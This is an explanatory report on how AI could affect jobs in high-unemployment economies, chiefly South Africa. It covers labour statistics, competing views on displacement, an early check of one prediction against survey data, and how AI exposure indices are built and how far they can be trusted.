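# AI job displacement in high-unemployment economies and the social consequences of long joblessness

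## High unemployment and how AI could affect it

AI job displacement is the loss of paid work to artificial intelligence. It happens when employers dismiss people whose tasks software can now do, or don't hire people they otherwise would have. Much of the world faces it with fairly low unemployment. In January, the South African news site TechCentral reported that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, projected a world unemployment rate of 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people. South Africa's rate is nearly seven times as high.

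The effect of AI job losses depends on how high unemployment already is. A bookkeeper replaced by software may find another job after a few bad months if vacancies are plentiful. When a third of the labour force is already searching, the same bookkeeper has to compete with many other people for each vacancy, and the school-leaver who would have started as the bookkeeper's junior may not get a first job at all.

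### What the unemployment rate counts

The official unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, meaning without work, looking for it and available to start. The labour force is the unemployed plus everyone who has a job. In the third quarter of 2026, South Africa had 8.6 million unemployed people and 16.8 million employed people, according to *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), a bulletin from SAnews, the government's news agency. The labour force was therefore about 25.4 million, and the unemployment rate was 33.7%.

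The numbers come from a survey of roughly 30,000 dwellings that Statistics South Africa (Stats SA), the national statistics office, runs every quarter. Stats SA's *Quarterly Labour Force Survey* (2026) defines employment broadly, counting anyone aged 15 to 64 who worked even one hour in the week before the interview. Its definition of unemployment is narrower because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, and people who stop looking are removed from both.

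Discouraged jobseekers are the largest group that the official unemployment rate misses. They want work and could start, but did not actively look for it in the previous four weeks, mainly because there were no jobs nearby, none fitted their skills, or they had lost hope. South Africa had 3.7 million of them in the third quarter. Stats SA counts them, with some smaller groups, as the potential labour force. It also publishes four measures of labour underutilisation (LU), which progressively include more of the people the official rate misses.

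| Measure | Whom it covers | South Africa, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LU1, the official rate | People without work who are looking and available | 33.7% |
| LU2 | The unemployed, plus people on short hours who want more | 36.5% |
| LU3 | The unemployed, plus the potential labour force | 44.0% |
| LU4 | The unemployed, people on short hours and the potential labour force | 46.3% |

Older studies of South Africa often quote an "expanded" unemployment rate instead. According to Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*, LU3 replaced it in the third quarter of 2025 and is slightly broader, though the first LU3 rate, 42.4%, was close to the last expanded rate, 42.9%.

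The choice of unemployment measure matters a good deal when looking for AI's effects in the statistics. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, South African employment fell by only 16,000, but the official unemployment rate rose from 32.7% to 33.6% because the number of unemployed people rose by 345,000. Over the same period, the number of discouraged jobseekers fell by 227,000, and LU3 rose only from 43.7% to 43.8%. These totals don't track individuals' movements between categories, but many discouraged jobseekers probably started looking for work again.

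The official unemployment rate could also fall if AI closed off junior office jobs and the young people who wanted them stopped applying. The share of working-age people who have a job, about 40% in South Africa, is probably the better number to watch because it doesn't depend on whether people without jobs are looking for work.

How long people are out of work is separate from how many are out of work. Long-term unemployment means being without a job and looking for one for a year or more. Economists use "scarring" to mean the lasting damage that a period without work does to a person's later pay, employment or health.

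### Young people

In South African statistics, youth means people aged 15 to 34. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.0 million of them were unemployed and 5.5 million were employed, an unemployment rate of 47.3%. Stats SA's *South Africa’s Youth and the Labour Market in Q1 2026* reported a first-quarter rate of 60.9% for people aged 15 to 24, the age range the ILO uses.

The 60.9% unemployment rate is a share of the labour force, not of everyone aged 15 to 24. Most South Africans that age are outside the labour force, many of them still studying. For this reason statisticians also count people who are not in employment, education or training (NEET). In the first quarter, 3.9 million South Africans aged 15 to 24 were NEET, or 37.6% of the age group. The share was 39.2% among women and 36.0% among men.

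Some NEET young people are still in the labour market. A 22-year-old who has finished school and applies for jobs every day is both NEET and unemployed, so UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) is not quite right to describe NEET young people as having left the labour market entirely. In South Africa, though, job-hunters are a minority of this group. Stats SA's rates imply that about 1.6 million people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in that quarter, so well over half of the 3.9 million NEET young people were not officially counted as unemployed.

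Global figures are far lower but have worsened slightly. The ILO put youth unemployment at 12.4% in 2025, or 67 million people, after a two-decade low in 2023. The NEET share was 20%, or 257 million. Youth unemployment rose in 105 countries between 2023 and 2025 and fell in 58. The ILO lists AI's effect on entry-level jobs among the causes, along with slower growth, geopolitical tension, a lack of new high-skilled jobs, and employers who want long experience from beginners. It expects a rate of 12.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

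### Joblessness takes different forms in different countries

South Africa is the main case of high open unemployment, in which very large numbers of people have no work at all and report this in surveys. Several of its neighbours, including Namibia, Botswana and Eswatini, share the pattern. Education partly protects South Africans from unemployment. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of those in the labour force who had not passed matric, the school-leaving examination, were unemployed, compared with 12.4% of graduates. Place matters about as much, with a rate of 47.5% in the Eastern Cape and 19.5% in the Western Cape.

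In Jordan, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, unemployment mainly affects educated young people, and a degree often does not protect them from it. The unemployment rate among Jordanian citizens was 21.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jordan News' *Jordanian Unemployment Rate Falls to 21% in Q2 2026*, and 16.1% among all residents, including foreigners. Al Masaeid (2026) finds that Jordanian unemployment is heavily concentrated among people aged 20 to 29 and declines after 30. Only 36% of the country's 2025 graduates were in the labour force, compared with more than 70% of earlier graduates. Al Masaeid thinks the gap probably reflects the time new graduates take to start looking for work, so poor figures for graduates should not automatically be attributed to AI.

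Jordan is part of a regional pattern. Agence Afrique's *L'OIT pointe du doigt le taux de chômage élevé chez les jeunes* (2026) reports that youth unemployment is higher in the Arab States (26.2%) and North Africa (22.6%) than anywhere else in the world. It also reports that at least one in three young people in both regions is not in employment, education or training (NEET).

India, the Philippines and Kenya have low official unemployment rates but a great deal of informal work, which is work without a contract, registration or social insurance and includes most small self-employment. A street vendor in Manila who sells for a few hours a week counts as employed under the one-hour rule. According to the ILO, many young people in developing economies take insecure work because they cannot afford a long spell of unemployment (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish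 job creation and looming AI risk*). Nearly nine in ten young workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work informally. For workers of all ages, the ILO expected 2.1 billion informal jobs in 2026, according to Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook*.

Informal work is hard to define, and Stats SA recently changed how it does so. It used to classify businesses as informal based on their registration and size, but now relies mainly on registration. A job can also be informal within a registered company. To identify informal jobs, Stats SA used to ask about medical aid and a written contract, but it now gives priority to social insurance or paid leave and sick leave, according to EWN's *Stats SA agrees to review parts of its Quarterly Labour Force Survey*. South African figures on informality from before the third quarter of 2025 are therefore not comparable with later ones.

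The World Bank classes all of these as low- and middle-income countries, a group that covers every economy below its high-income line. Their differences limit how far findings from one apply to another. India and the Philippines are relevant to South Africa because they have large industries selling office work and software to foreign clients, so any effect of AI on that trade should appear there early. The way British or American clients respond to a cheaper alternative there should predict fairly well how they respond in Cape Town, since the clients and the software may be the same.

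Evidence on what happens to workers after they lose their jobs transfers poorly between the Philippines and South Africa. South Africa's informal sector employs about 3.5 million people, only a fifth of those with jobs. A Filipino call-centre worker who loses a job may well move into poorly paid informal work and still count as employed. A South African one is more likely to become unemployed or leave the labour force. The same shock could therefore raise the unemployment rate in South Africa but leave it flat in the Philippines, where a flat rate would be weak evidence that workers had lost nothing. Earnings data, where they exist, would allow a better comparison.

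### From what AI can do to jobs lost

Public debate tends to blur the difference between a job's exposure to AI and its complementarity with AI. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Complementarity is the degree to which an exposed job still needs a person, so that AI helps the worker more than it replaces them. Magistrates and data-entry clerks are both exposed, because they spend the day on documents that AI can read and write. The magistrate's job has higher complementarity because the law requires a magistrate to decide the case, a protection the clerk lacks.

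Adoption is the use of AI by firms or workers. Displacement is the loss of work that people would otherwise have been paid to do, through dismissal or through hiring that never happens. A job can be highly exposed to AI in a firm that has not bought any, and a firm can use AI every day and keep all its staff because it has more work than it can handle. Displaced people do not always become unemployed, since some find other work.

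According to the ILO, exposure to AI is lower in poor countries than in rich ones because more people in poor countries farm and fewer do office work. Exposure also varies within countries. The ILO identifies clerical and administrative jobs as the main exposed jobs among young workers. In early 2026, clerks made up 13.8% of employed South Africans aged 15 to 34, compared with about 11% of employed South Africans of all ages.

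By the end of 2026, AI agents have become much more capable. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In software, agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, including writing the code, running it and fixing what fails. In offices, they can draft and check documents, work through spreadsheets, deal with email and answer routine customer queries. They still make errors, so a firm that replaces a clerk with an agent may still need a person to check its work.

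### How AI can cost jobs

Local firms can replace existing staff with AI. An insurer in Johannesburg, for example, could install a system to process claims and then dismiss most of its claims staff. Low pay gives workers some protection, because AI services cost roughly the same in Johannesburg as in London, but a Johannesburg firm saves less in salary for each worker it replaces.

Local firms can also stop hiring, which is cheaper than dismissing workers and draws less attention. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, 15% of them leave each year for ordinary reasons, and it replaces none of them. After three years it has about 61 clerks and has dismissed nobody. The people who lose out never worked there and mostly won't know that a job would have existed, which also makes this kind of loss hard for researchers to find. Young people would be affected most. Le Poidevin notes that clerical, administrative,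 sales and manufacturing jobs have traditionally been the way into work for people leaving school or university, and that the ILO expects longer queues for these jobs as their number shrinks.

Finally, AI adoption in other countries could eliminate local jobs. Business process outsourcing (BPO) is call-centre, back-office and similar work done for clients who are often abroad; South Africans also call it global business services. If a British retailer lets an AI system answer its customers, it can end its contract with a call centre in Durban. These jobs could disappear without any South African company adopting AI, so a survey of AI use among South African companies could show very little of it. Freelancers who sell design or code online to foreign clients face the same risk, and their clients have no contract to end.

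### How AI can add jobs

AI can make a firm's output cheaper, and customers may then buy more of it. Suppose that AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, that wages are half the cost, and that the AI itself is free. The cost then falls by a quarter, but sales have to double to keep the same number of people in work. If the firm passes on the whole saving, sales of some services might double, particularly ones that few people could afford before, but that would be a large response to a 25% price cut. Customers who buy no more than before will have money left over, and what they spend it on will employ people, though not necessarily in the same country.

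AI could also create jobs by helping people start businesses. Someone who could never have afforded a bookkeeper, a web developer and a lawyer can now get passable help with all of that work for little money, and may start a business that later hires. AI could also increase exports if it lets a small company in Nairobi or Amman write good English and competent code for clients it could not previously have served. But those clients have the same tools and may decide to do the work themselves.

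Even if as many jobs were gained as lost, the new jobs might go to different people. The ILO finds that jobs in science, engineering, healthcare and information technology are still growing in most countries. But a 20-year-old without matric who might have answered phones cannot move straight into one of them. The ILO also judges that young Africans are less exposed than others to disruption from AI, but less able to benefit from it.

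## The main views and where they disagree

Economists, officials and activists disagree about what AI will do to countries that already have too few jobs. The crisis view is that AI will worsen unemployment by removing office jobs and the junior posts in which young people start. The opportunity view is that poorer countries have few jobs that AI can replace and much to gain from it, so the larger danger is adopting it too slowly. The structural view draws on research older than the AI debate, which suggests that both sides overestimate AI's importance. Mass unemployment in a country like South Africa goes back decades, and joblessness may not lead to disorder as readily as people assume.

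### The crisis view

The best-known warnings come from Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, she called AI's effect on the labour market a "slow-moving tsunami", according to allAfrica's *AI Could Widen Inequality, Disrupt Youth Employment, IMF Warns* (2026). She said AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs. That figure includes jobs AI would improve, so it is not a forecast of job losses. The effects she described as already visible were in advanced economies.

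She argues that young people start in routine jobs and learn enough there to move up, so if employers automate those jobs, school-leavers lose the training as well as the wage.

The loss of entry-level work matters more where first jobs are already rare. Only 10.1% of South Africans aged 15 to 24 have a job, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Is the Land of Ai Contradiction* (2026). Tsipursky (2026), in *South Africa cannot afford an AI-ready generation with nowhere to start*, argues that such a country cannot treat this loss as minor.

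Office work has also been one of the few areas of job growth in South Africa. TIPS, a South African research institute for industrial policy, found that only business services and logistics added jobs in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If AI shrinks office employment, few other industries would be adding jobs to replace those lost.

In *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, Isabel Ortiz, a former director at the ILO, and the software engineer Bill Shoulder trace how job losses lead to political damage (Ortiz 2026). They start with the clerks, translators, legal assistants and customer-service staff whose pay supports middle-class households. When those households lose income, they spend less, so shops and small firms sell less and invest less, and the economy can settle into weak demand and low wages. Tax revenue and social security contributions fall just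 as more people need help. Governments respond by cutting services and raising fees, so the rich buy private care and everyone else relies on failing public services. People who see the gains going to a small elite lose trust in democracy, and scapegoating becomes easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Social Contract*, a longer essay from the United Nations research institute UNRISD, makes the same argument and adds that governments may use coercion to manage the discontent.

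The early steps of the argument are ordinary economics, but the last ones are closer to conjecture. Neither text gives an example of a country where technology destroyed jobs and authoritarian rule followed. Ortiz also reads too much into the IMF's numbers. She writes that 24% of jobs in emerging markets are at high risk of displacement, and treats the equivalent 18% in low-income countries as jobs lost. As the UNRISD essay explains, the IMF's figures measure jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, not job losses. The argument about pensions also needs adjusting for South Africa, which funds its old-age grant from general taxation. Lower employment there would strain the grant through the government's budget rather than through missing contributions.

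Holders of the crisis view concede a good deal. Georgieva told a panel at the same meetings that "the net impact is positive", as Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported. Her worry was that many of the new jobs are badly paid services, so that young people who would have gone into professional routine work end up serving coffee. (On the same day she said AI's risks might exceed its opportunities without safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), but that was a judgement on the technology as a whole.)

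Her concession probably applies less to South Africans than to Americans. The service jobs she described come from spending by people who profit from the AI investment boom, and most of those people live outside South Africa. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) reports her saying that the United States, China, India and parts of Asia were capturing the large upgrades to growth. A graduate in the Eastern Cape may not be able to find even the café job that would be a step down for a graduate in Seattle.

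Ortiz writes that "none of this is inevitable" and wants governments to tax AI profits and use the money to protect incomes. Naidoo (2026), in *South Africa’s AI strategy must be pro-employment*, also presents displacement as a choice, arguing that South Africa could steer AI towards helping workers.

### Belling's prediction and the figures so far

Most statements of the crisis view are too vague to test, but Ayal Belling made a testable prediction in February 2026. In *AI is bringing unemployment to the middle class*, he predicted that employment figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 would show an accelerating decline in South African office jobs. Belling has a stake in the argument because he founded Organising for Work, a movement of unemployed South Africans, and organises for Progress, a new party that wants the state to guarantee everyone work.

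He added four predictions for February 2027. The job losses would top the agenda of the president's State of the Nation Address. The Treasury would respond urgently and with money. The Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, would start to weigh unemployment when setting interest rates. And the public mood would shift noticeably, if superficially, towards a feeling that the whole country was in the same trouble. These predictions rest on the claim that middle-class job losses will create an urgency that working-class unemployment never has.

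Belling reasoned that AI would first take over work that people can do entirely on a laptop, starting with junior tasks. He thought AI needed two more breakthroughs to replace senior staff: learning new skills on the job and working for hours or days without help. He expected both within one to three years, and agents have since made a lot of progress on working without help in software. However, his evidence on hiring came from the United States, and South African firms may behave differently.

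The fourth-quarter figures are due in early 2027. Until then, the best evidence is Stats SA's breakdown by occupation for the second quarter of 2026, which shows that the four groups closest to "office jobs" all shrank over the year.

| Occupation | Second quarter 2025 (thousands) | Second quarter 2026 (thousands) | Change (thousands) | 95% confidence interval (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1,507 | 1,459 | −49 | −189 to +92 |
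| Professionals | 983 | 916 | −67 | −176 to +41 |
| Technicians | 1,565 | 1,460 | −105 | −233 to +23 |
| Clerks | 1,813 | 1,788 | −26 | −164 to +112 |

Together the four groups lost about 245,000 jobs, or 4.2%, while total employment fell by 0.4%. Each group's confidence interval includes zero, so none of the four changes is statistically significant by itself. The combined fall is slightly stronger evidence. If the sampling errors in the four groups are independent, which is only roughly true, it has a margin of error of about 260,000 jobs and just misses statistical significance.

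The losses may also be accelerating. About 100,000 of the jobs were lost in the latest quarter, compared with an average of about 48,000 a quarter over the previous three. But data from a single quarter are very noisy, and some of the change may be seasonal.

The job losses do not look much like the effect of AI. Clerks are the most exposed to AI of the four groups, but they lost the smallest share of their jobs, 1.4%, while professionals and technicians each lost almost 7%. Those two groups include teachers and nurses. Community and social services, the industry that covers most schools, hospitals and government offices, lost 101,000 jobs over the same year. Tight public budgets could explain much of the decline. So even if office jobs fall as Belling predicted, that would not show that AI was the cause.

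Later figures are some evidence against his view. Employment in finance rose by 111,000 in the third quarter, according to a Stats SA statement carried in *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* (Gibson, 2026). Stats SA's "finance" category includes insurance, real estate and business services, so it covers many office workers, but also people who don't work at a desk, such as security guards. The survey's margin of error for the industry's annual change is about 200,000. Total employment rose by 101,000 in the quarter, but the number of employed people aged 15 to 34 fell by 5,000.

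Vacancy figures provide a little more evidence against the prediction. Malinga (2026) reports in *AI threatens SA jobs despite rising vacancies* that vacancies on the recruitment site Pnet rose in a year by 48% for bank tellers, whom Pnet rates as being at high risk from AI, and by 72% for tax specialists. But Pnet was listing occupations in demand, so its figures can't show what happened to office vacancies in general.

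Graduate unemployment rose from 10.3% when Belling wrote to 12.4% in the second quarter, which is evidence for the opposite view. Part of the rise may be seasonal, because new graduates start looking for work early in the year, but the rate was also higher than a year earlier.

The columnist Lindsey Schutters wrote in October that South Africa's conversation about AI had moved on from panic about jobs to autonomous agents, unauthorised use of AI at work and cybersecurity. That is one writer's impression, but it is roughly the opposite of the change in national mood that Belling expected. His main prediction has not yet been settled.

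### The opportunity view

The World Bank (2026) made the fullest case for the opportunity view in its *World Development Report 2026*, published in August. It argued that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2%, more than three times as many.

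A better reason for optimism may be that poor countries have so little skilled help. Software that helps a nurse make a diagnosis where there is no doctor takes nobody's job. Ayobami (2026), in *AI*, reports that World Bank president Ajay Banga gave the example of a farmer who photographs a diseased crop with a basic phone and gets advice on treating it. The same service could link the farmer to seed, credit and insurance. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, says countries can get such benefits from small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions, without large models or big data centres of their own.

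The Bank's economists also argue, against those who would slow AI down, that the current path is bad too. Developing economies are growing at their slowest average rate in three decades. Banga told the Bangkok meetings that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries would reach working age over the next decade, against a projected 420 million new jobs. Keeping AI out would not narrow that gap.

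Franziska Ohnsorge, the Bank's chief economist for South Asia, said in April that as firms and people adopt AI, they will find productive uses for it and their businesses will grow and hire, according to Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). About 280 million young South Asians will reach working age in the next 10 to 15 years, so she wants governments to remove obstacles that stop firms from adopting AI and expanding. She thinks small AI tools would spread the gains beyond a few large companies.

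The argument's weak point is its assumption that growth leads to hiring. AI could raise productivity in an estimated 16.2% of jobs, but that estimate doesn't show whether sales will grow enough for firms to want more workers, and new customers are hard to find in a country with slow growth.

The 4.5% figure is also an average, and South Africa's share is probably higher because the country has comparatively few farmers and many clerks. Even 4.5% of South African jobs is about 750,000. If everyone in those jobs lost them and kept looking without success, the unemployment rate would rise by about three percentage points. The figure counts only existing jobs, so it leaves out those that firms would have created later.

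The Bank itself warns that AI could widen gaps between countries, increase inequality within them, concentrate market power and weaken social cohesion. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet access. Ohnsorge likewise said that AI is a real opportunity only "if the environment is right". The IMF's *Unlocking the Potential* (July 2026), a study of AI in sub-Saharan Africa, lists power, internet access, skills and weak institutions as the main constraints on adoption. These obstacles give local clerks some protection, though not for work done for foreign clients, and they also hold back firms that might have hired more clerks.

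### The structural view

In 1994, the year apartheid ended, 39% of South African adults had a job, according to TIPS, which attributes the low figure to joblessness entrenched under apartheid. The share peaked at 44% in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT, and had slipped to 42.4% just before the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 39.6%, according to Stats SA. The international norm is around 60%. Figures from the 1990s are not strictly comparable with recent ones, but the share seems to be about the same as in 1994.

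The number of unemployed people also rose from 5.2 million at the end of 2015 to 7.8 million at the end of 2025, and the share who were long-term unemployed rose from 66.9% to 79.7%, according to Creamer Media's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026). AI may have contributed to these increases at the very end of that decade, but it cannot explain the earlier ones.

Labour economists have mostly looked for the causes of unemployment in the structure of the economy. *Why Has Unemployment Risen in the New South Africa?* (Banerjee, Galiani and colleagues, 2008) attributes the rise after 1994 more to lasting changes than to temporary shocks. Many more people, especially African women, began looking for work while mines and farms were shedding workers. Employers elsewhere increasingly wanted skills that most of the new job seekers lacked.

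They lacked them largely because of apartheid. The state had given Black children deliberately inferior schooling, reserved many skilled jobs for white workers and restricted Black-owned businesses. Schooling is still unequal, and people without matric are about three times as likely to be unemployed as graduates.

Apartheid also left many Black South Africans living far from jobs, because planners confined them to townships on the edges of cities and to rural "homelands" with little industry. Hausmann and colleagues, in *Growth Through Inclusion in South Africa* (2023), a study from Harvard University's Growth Lab, name this spatial exclusion as one of two main reasons for the country's poor performance. Someone without a wage in an outlying township may have to pay for a long taxi ride to every interview. In the Eastern Cape, which contains two former homelands, 28.9% of working-age people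 have a job, compared with 54.6% in the Western Cape.

The other reason Hausmann and colleagues give is the collapse of the state's ability to provide basics such as electricity and rail freight, which has held back growth. TIPS calculates that South Africa had 4.2% more jobs in late 2025 than in 2019, but 8% more people.

Belling calculates that South Africa had 17.1 million people in work and would need 24.8 million to match the average for upper-middle-income countries. That shortfall of 7.7 million is about ten times the 750,000 jobs that would be at risk under the World Bank's average.

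AI's effect could still be large. The older causes explain why unemployment is already so high, while the argument about AI concerns what will happen next. A country with 30% unemployment because of apartheid and slow growth could gain another three percentage points because of AI. AI could also repeat the pattern Banerjee and colleagues described, in which mines and farms that had employed people with little schooling came to need fewer of them. Call centres and offices may now come to need fewer people with matric.

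The other half of the structural view is about whether unemployment leads to violence. Christopher Cramer, a political economist at SOAS University of London, reviewed the research in *Unemployment and Participation in Violence* (2010), a background paper for an earlier World Development Report, and found little good evidence that unemployment generally leads to violent conflict. The usual argument is that a jobless young man gives up little by joining a gang or a militia. Cramer objected that countries at war rarely have labour statistics good enough to test this, and that "unemployed" is hard to define where nearly everyone does some informal work. He also pointed out that work can itself lead to violence when employers treat people brutally. In his view, whether joblessness contributes to violence depends on local politics, institutions and what work means to people.

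South Africa has held regular elections through three decades of mass unemployment, which counts against a simple version of Ortiz's argument, but it has also had a great deal of violent crime and protest. Cramer was writing mainly about poor countries with recent wars, while Ortiz and Belling are worried about people who had a secure office job or good reason to expect one. These people may react differently from those who never had or expected such a job. Cramer's doubts are a good reason not to assume that disorder will follow, but they do not rule it out.

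### What would count against each view

The first disagreement is over how many jobs AI can replace and how widely firms use it. The IMF's 24% for emerging markets and the World Bank's 4.5% for low- and middle-income countries leave very different impressions, though they measure different things. Evidence that few South African jobs are replaceable, or that firms barely use AI, would seriously weaken the crisis view, while widespread use of AI mainly to cut staff would count against the opportunity view.

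Junior hiring is a more direct test. Holders of the crisis view expect it to fall in occupations exposed to AI. If it holds steady there as AI spreads, they are wrong, or at least too early. The structural view becomes less convincing if junior hiring falls much further in exposed jobs than in others and the economic cycle can't explain the difference, because schooling, distance and slow growth affect both kinds of job.

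AI's effects on jobs should show up early in call centres, software outsourcing and online freelancing. If Ohnsorge is right, firms in these trades will use AI to win more business and will hire more people. If their sales rise while their workforce shrinks, that would be evidence against her argument. Steady job growth would be hard to reconcile with the crisis view.

What happens to displaced workers also matters. If most soon find work at similar pay, the crisis view fails even if AI removes many jobs. If most instead face long unemployment or much worse work, a net gain in employment does little to help them. The case for alarm would also be weaker if the harm to health and later earnings faded quickly, but if it lasted for years, even a modest number of AI job losses would do serious damage.

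The crisis view's claim about crime and unrest requires evidence that unemployment causes them, not just a correlation, since poor places may have both high unemployment and high crime for other reasons. Good studies that found no effect would remove the last part of Ortiz's argument. Finding an effect in nearly every country, whatever its politics or welfare system, would count against Cramer.

The results of policy can also test these views. If cheaper transport, better schools and faster growth create few jobs, the structural diagnosis is incomplete. The opportunity view is wrong about jobs, which matter most to the unemployed, if countries fix their electricity and internet and firms adopt AI but still don't hire.

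## How many jobs AI could take and how far firms use it

Estimates of the share of jobs AI threatens in poorer countries range from the World Bank's 4.5% to the IMF's 24%. Both come from exposure indices, which score occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Surveys of firms measure how many actually use AI.

### How researchers build an exposure index

Researchers first split each occupation into tasks, many of them using O\*NET, a US government database that covers 923 occupations and has 18,796 task entries. Human experts or AI models then score every task. In the most influential scheme, from 2023, raters judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a task scores 1 if a general AI system could do this by itself, ½ if it would also need extra software, access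 to the employer's own systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Suppose an accounts clerk spends 50% of the week entering and matching invoices (scored 1), 30% answering queries that AI could handle only with access to the firm's records (½), and 20% handling cash and paper files (0). The clerk's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. This does not mean that AI will do 65% of the job or that 65% of clerks will lose their jobs.

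To get a national figure, researchers can multiply each occupation's score by its share of employment and add up the results. The IMF and the World Bank instead sort occupations into groups and report each group's share of workers.

Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle whether ½ is the right score for tasks that need software nobody has built yet. The clerk's score falls to 0.50 if only what AI can do unaided counts, and rises to 0.80 if the unbuilt software counts in full. When they rescored the whole O\*NET list for 2026, most of the difference from the 2023 scores came from tasks that depend on such software.

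### Why the estimates differ so much

The World Bank's figures use an index that the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published in 2025. It scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI modelling. The index sorts occupations by their average exposure and by how much exposure varies between tasks. The variation matters because AI may easily handle a psychologist's notes but not the sessions with patients, so the job still needs a person. In data entry, by contrast, nearly every task is exposed. Only occupations with consistently high exposure count as open to automation, while those with lower or more mixed exposure count as open to assistance.

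The World Bank puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries in the automation group, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could assist, which make up 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and roughly 18% in high-income ones. In total, about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI.

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach the IMF (2024) used to reach its 24% for emerging markets. It starts with the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities a job requires. It then estimates complementarity from how much training the job takes and its working conditions, such as how serious a mistake would be.

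Estimates for the Philippines and Latin America show the same gap between exposure to AI and risk of displacement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) uses IMF-style measures and finds that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI, but around 60% of those are also in jobs highly complementary to it. That leaves about 13% of all workers with high exposure and low complementarity. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites ILO and World Bank estimates that generative AI could affect 26–38% of jobs in Latin America but seriously threatens only 2–5% with automation.

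| Source | Countries | Exposed jobs | Jobs most open to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Low- and middle-income | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| World Bank | High-income | about 32% | 14.2% |
| IMF | Emerging markets | 40% | 24% |
| IMF | Advanced economies | 60% | 33% |
| Cucio and Hennig | Philippines | about 33% | about 13% |
| *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* | Latin America | 26–38% | 2–5% |

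The World Bank's narrower count is probably the better guide to job losses over the next few years, because employers can more easily do without workers when AI can do nearly all of their tasks. The IMF's category is better read as the jobs that could be lost later if AI keeps improving and employers come to trust it. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that complementarity may fade as that happens.

### How reliable the scores are

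The indices agree fairly well on which occupations are more exposed. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a British study, built the same index nine times, each time with a different AI rater. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks scored on average 37 percentile points higher than manual, service and sales workers, and the gap was at least 31 points with every rater. The World Bank compared six existing measures and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91.

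But this agreement is about how jobs rank, and the number at risk depends on where researchers set the cutoff. The raters could also share the same mistakes. The 2023 scores, which came from GPT-4, put the exposure of general paediatricians at 48%. Mouchel and colleagues give this as an example of how such scores can overstate AI's reach.

Most indices also use fixed descriptions of jobs, although employers keep changing what jobs involve. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measured exposure from the text of individual job adverts and found that it had declined over time. Within highly exposed occupations, exposure fell most in adverts for junior posts. Employers may be removing the tasks that AI can do from these jobs. An index with fixed task lists would miss this change, as well as any new tasks and occupations that AI creates.

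The most serious problem with the 2023 scores is their age, since economists still use them in 2026 although they predate today's agents. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) updates its scores with each generation of AI, from chatbots to reasoning models and agents. Mouchel and colleagues had their raters assume an agent that can use a browser and ordinary office programs. Surprisingly, fewer workers are exposed on their main index than on the 2023 scores if tasks that need extra software still score ½, partly because they adjusted their scores towards people's actual use of the AI model Claude, which lowered them. More workers are exposed on their index than on the 2023 scores if only what AI can do unaided counts.

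AI agents may increase the number of jobs that can be automated more than the number exposed to AI. A chatbot can help a clerk by drafting letters, but an agent can replace the clerk by reading the incoming mail, checking the account, and writing and filing the reply. If better agents could automate half of the jobs that AI can now only assist, the share of jobs open to automation in low- and middle-income countries would rise from 4.5%, the World Bank's estimate, to 12.6%, close to the present share in rich countries, while total exposure would stay the same.

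### Why poorer countries could get the losses first

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applies the ILO index to 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. It finds that most of the jobs AI could replace are already online, even in poor countries, while many of the jobs AI could assist are not.

This is because jobs open to automation are mainly clerical and professional, and people in them already work with digital files. Jobs open to assistance include shopkeeping and driving, which people can do without the internet. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in jobs open to automation, and 72% of these graduates have internet access. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. Across the 49 countries with usable data, AI could assist 441.8 million jobs, but 66.9 million of them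 belong to people without internet access.

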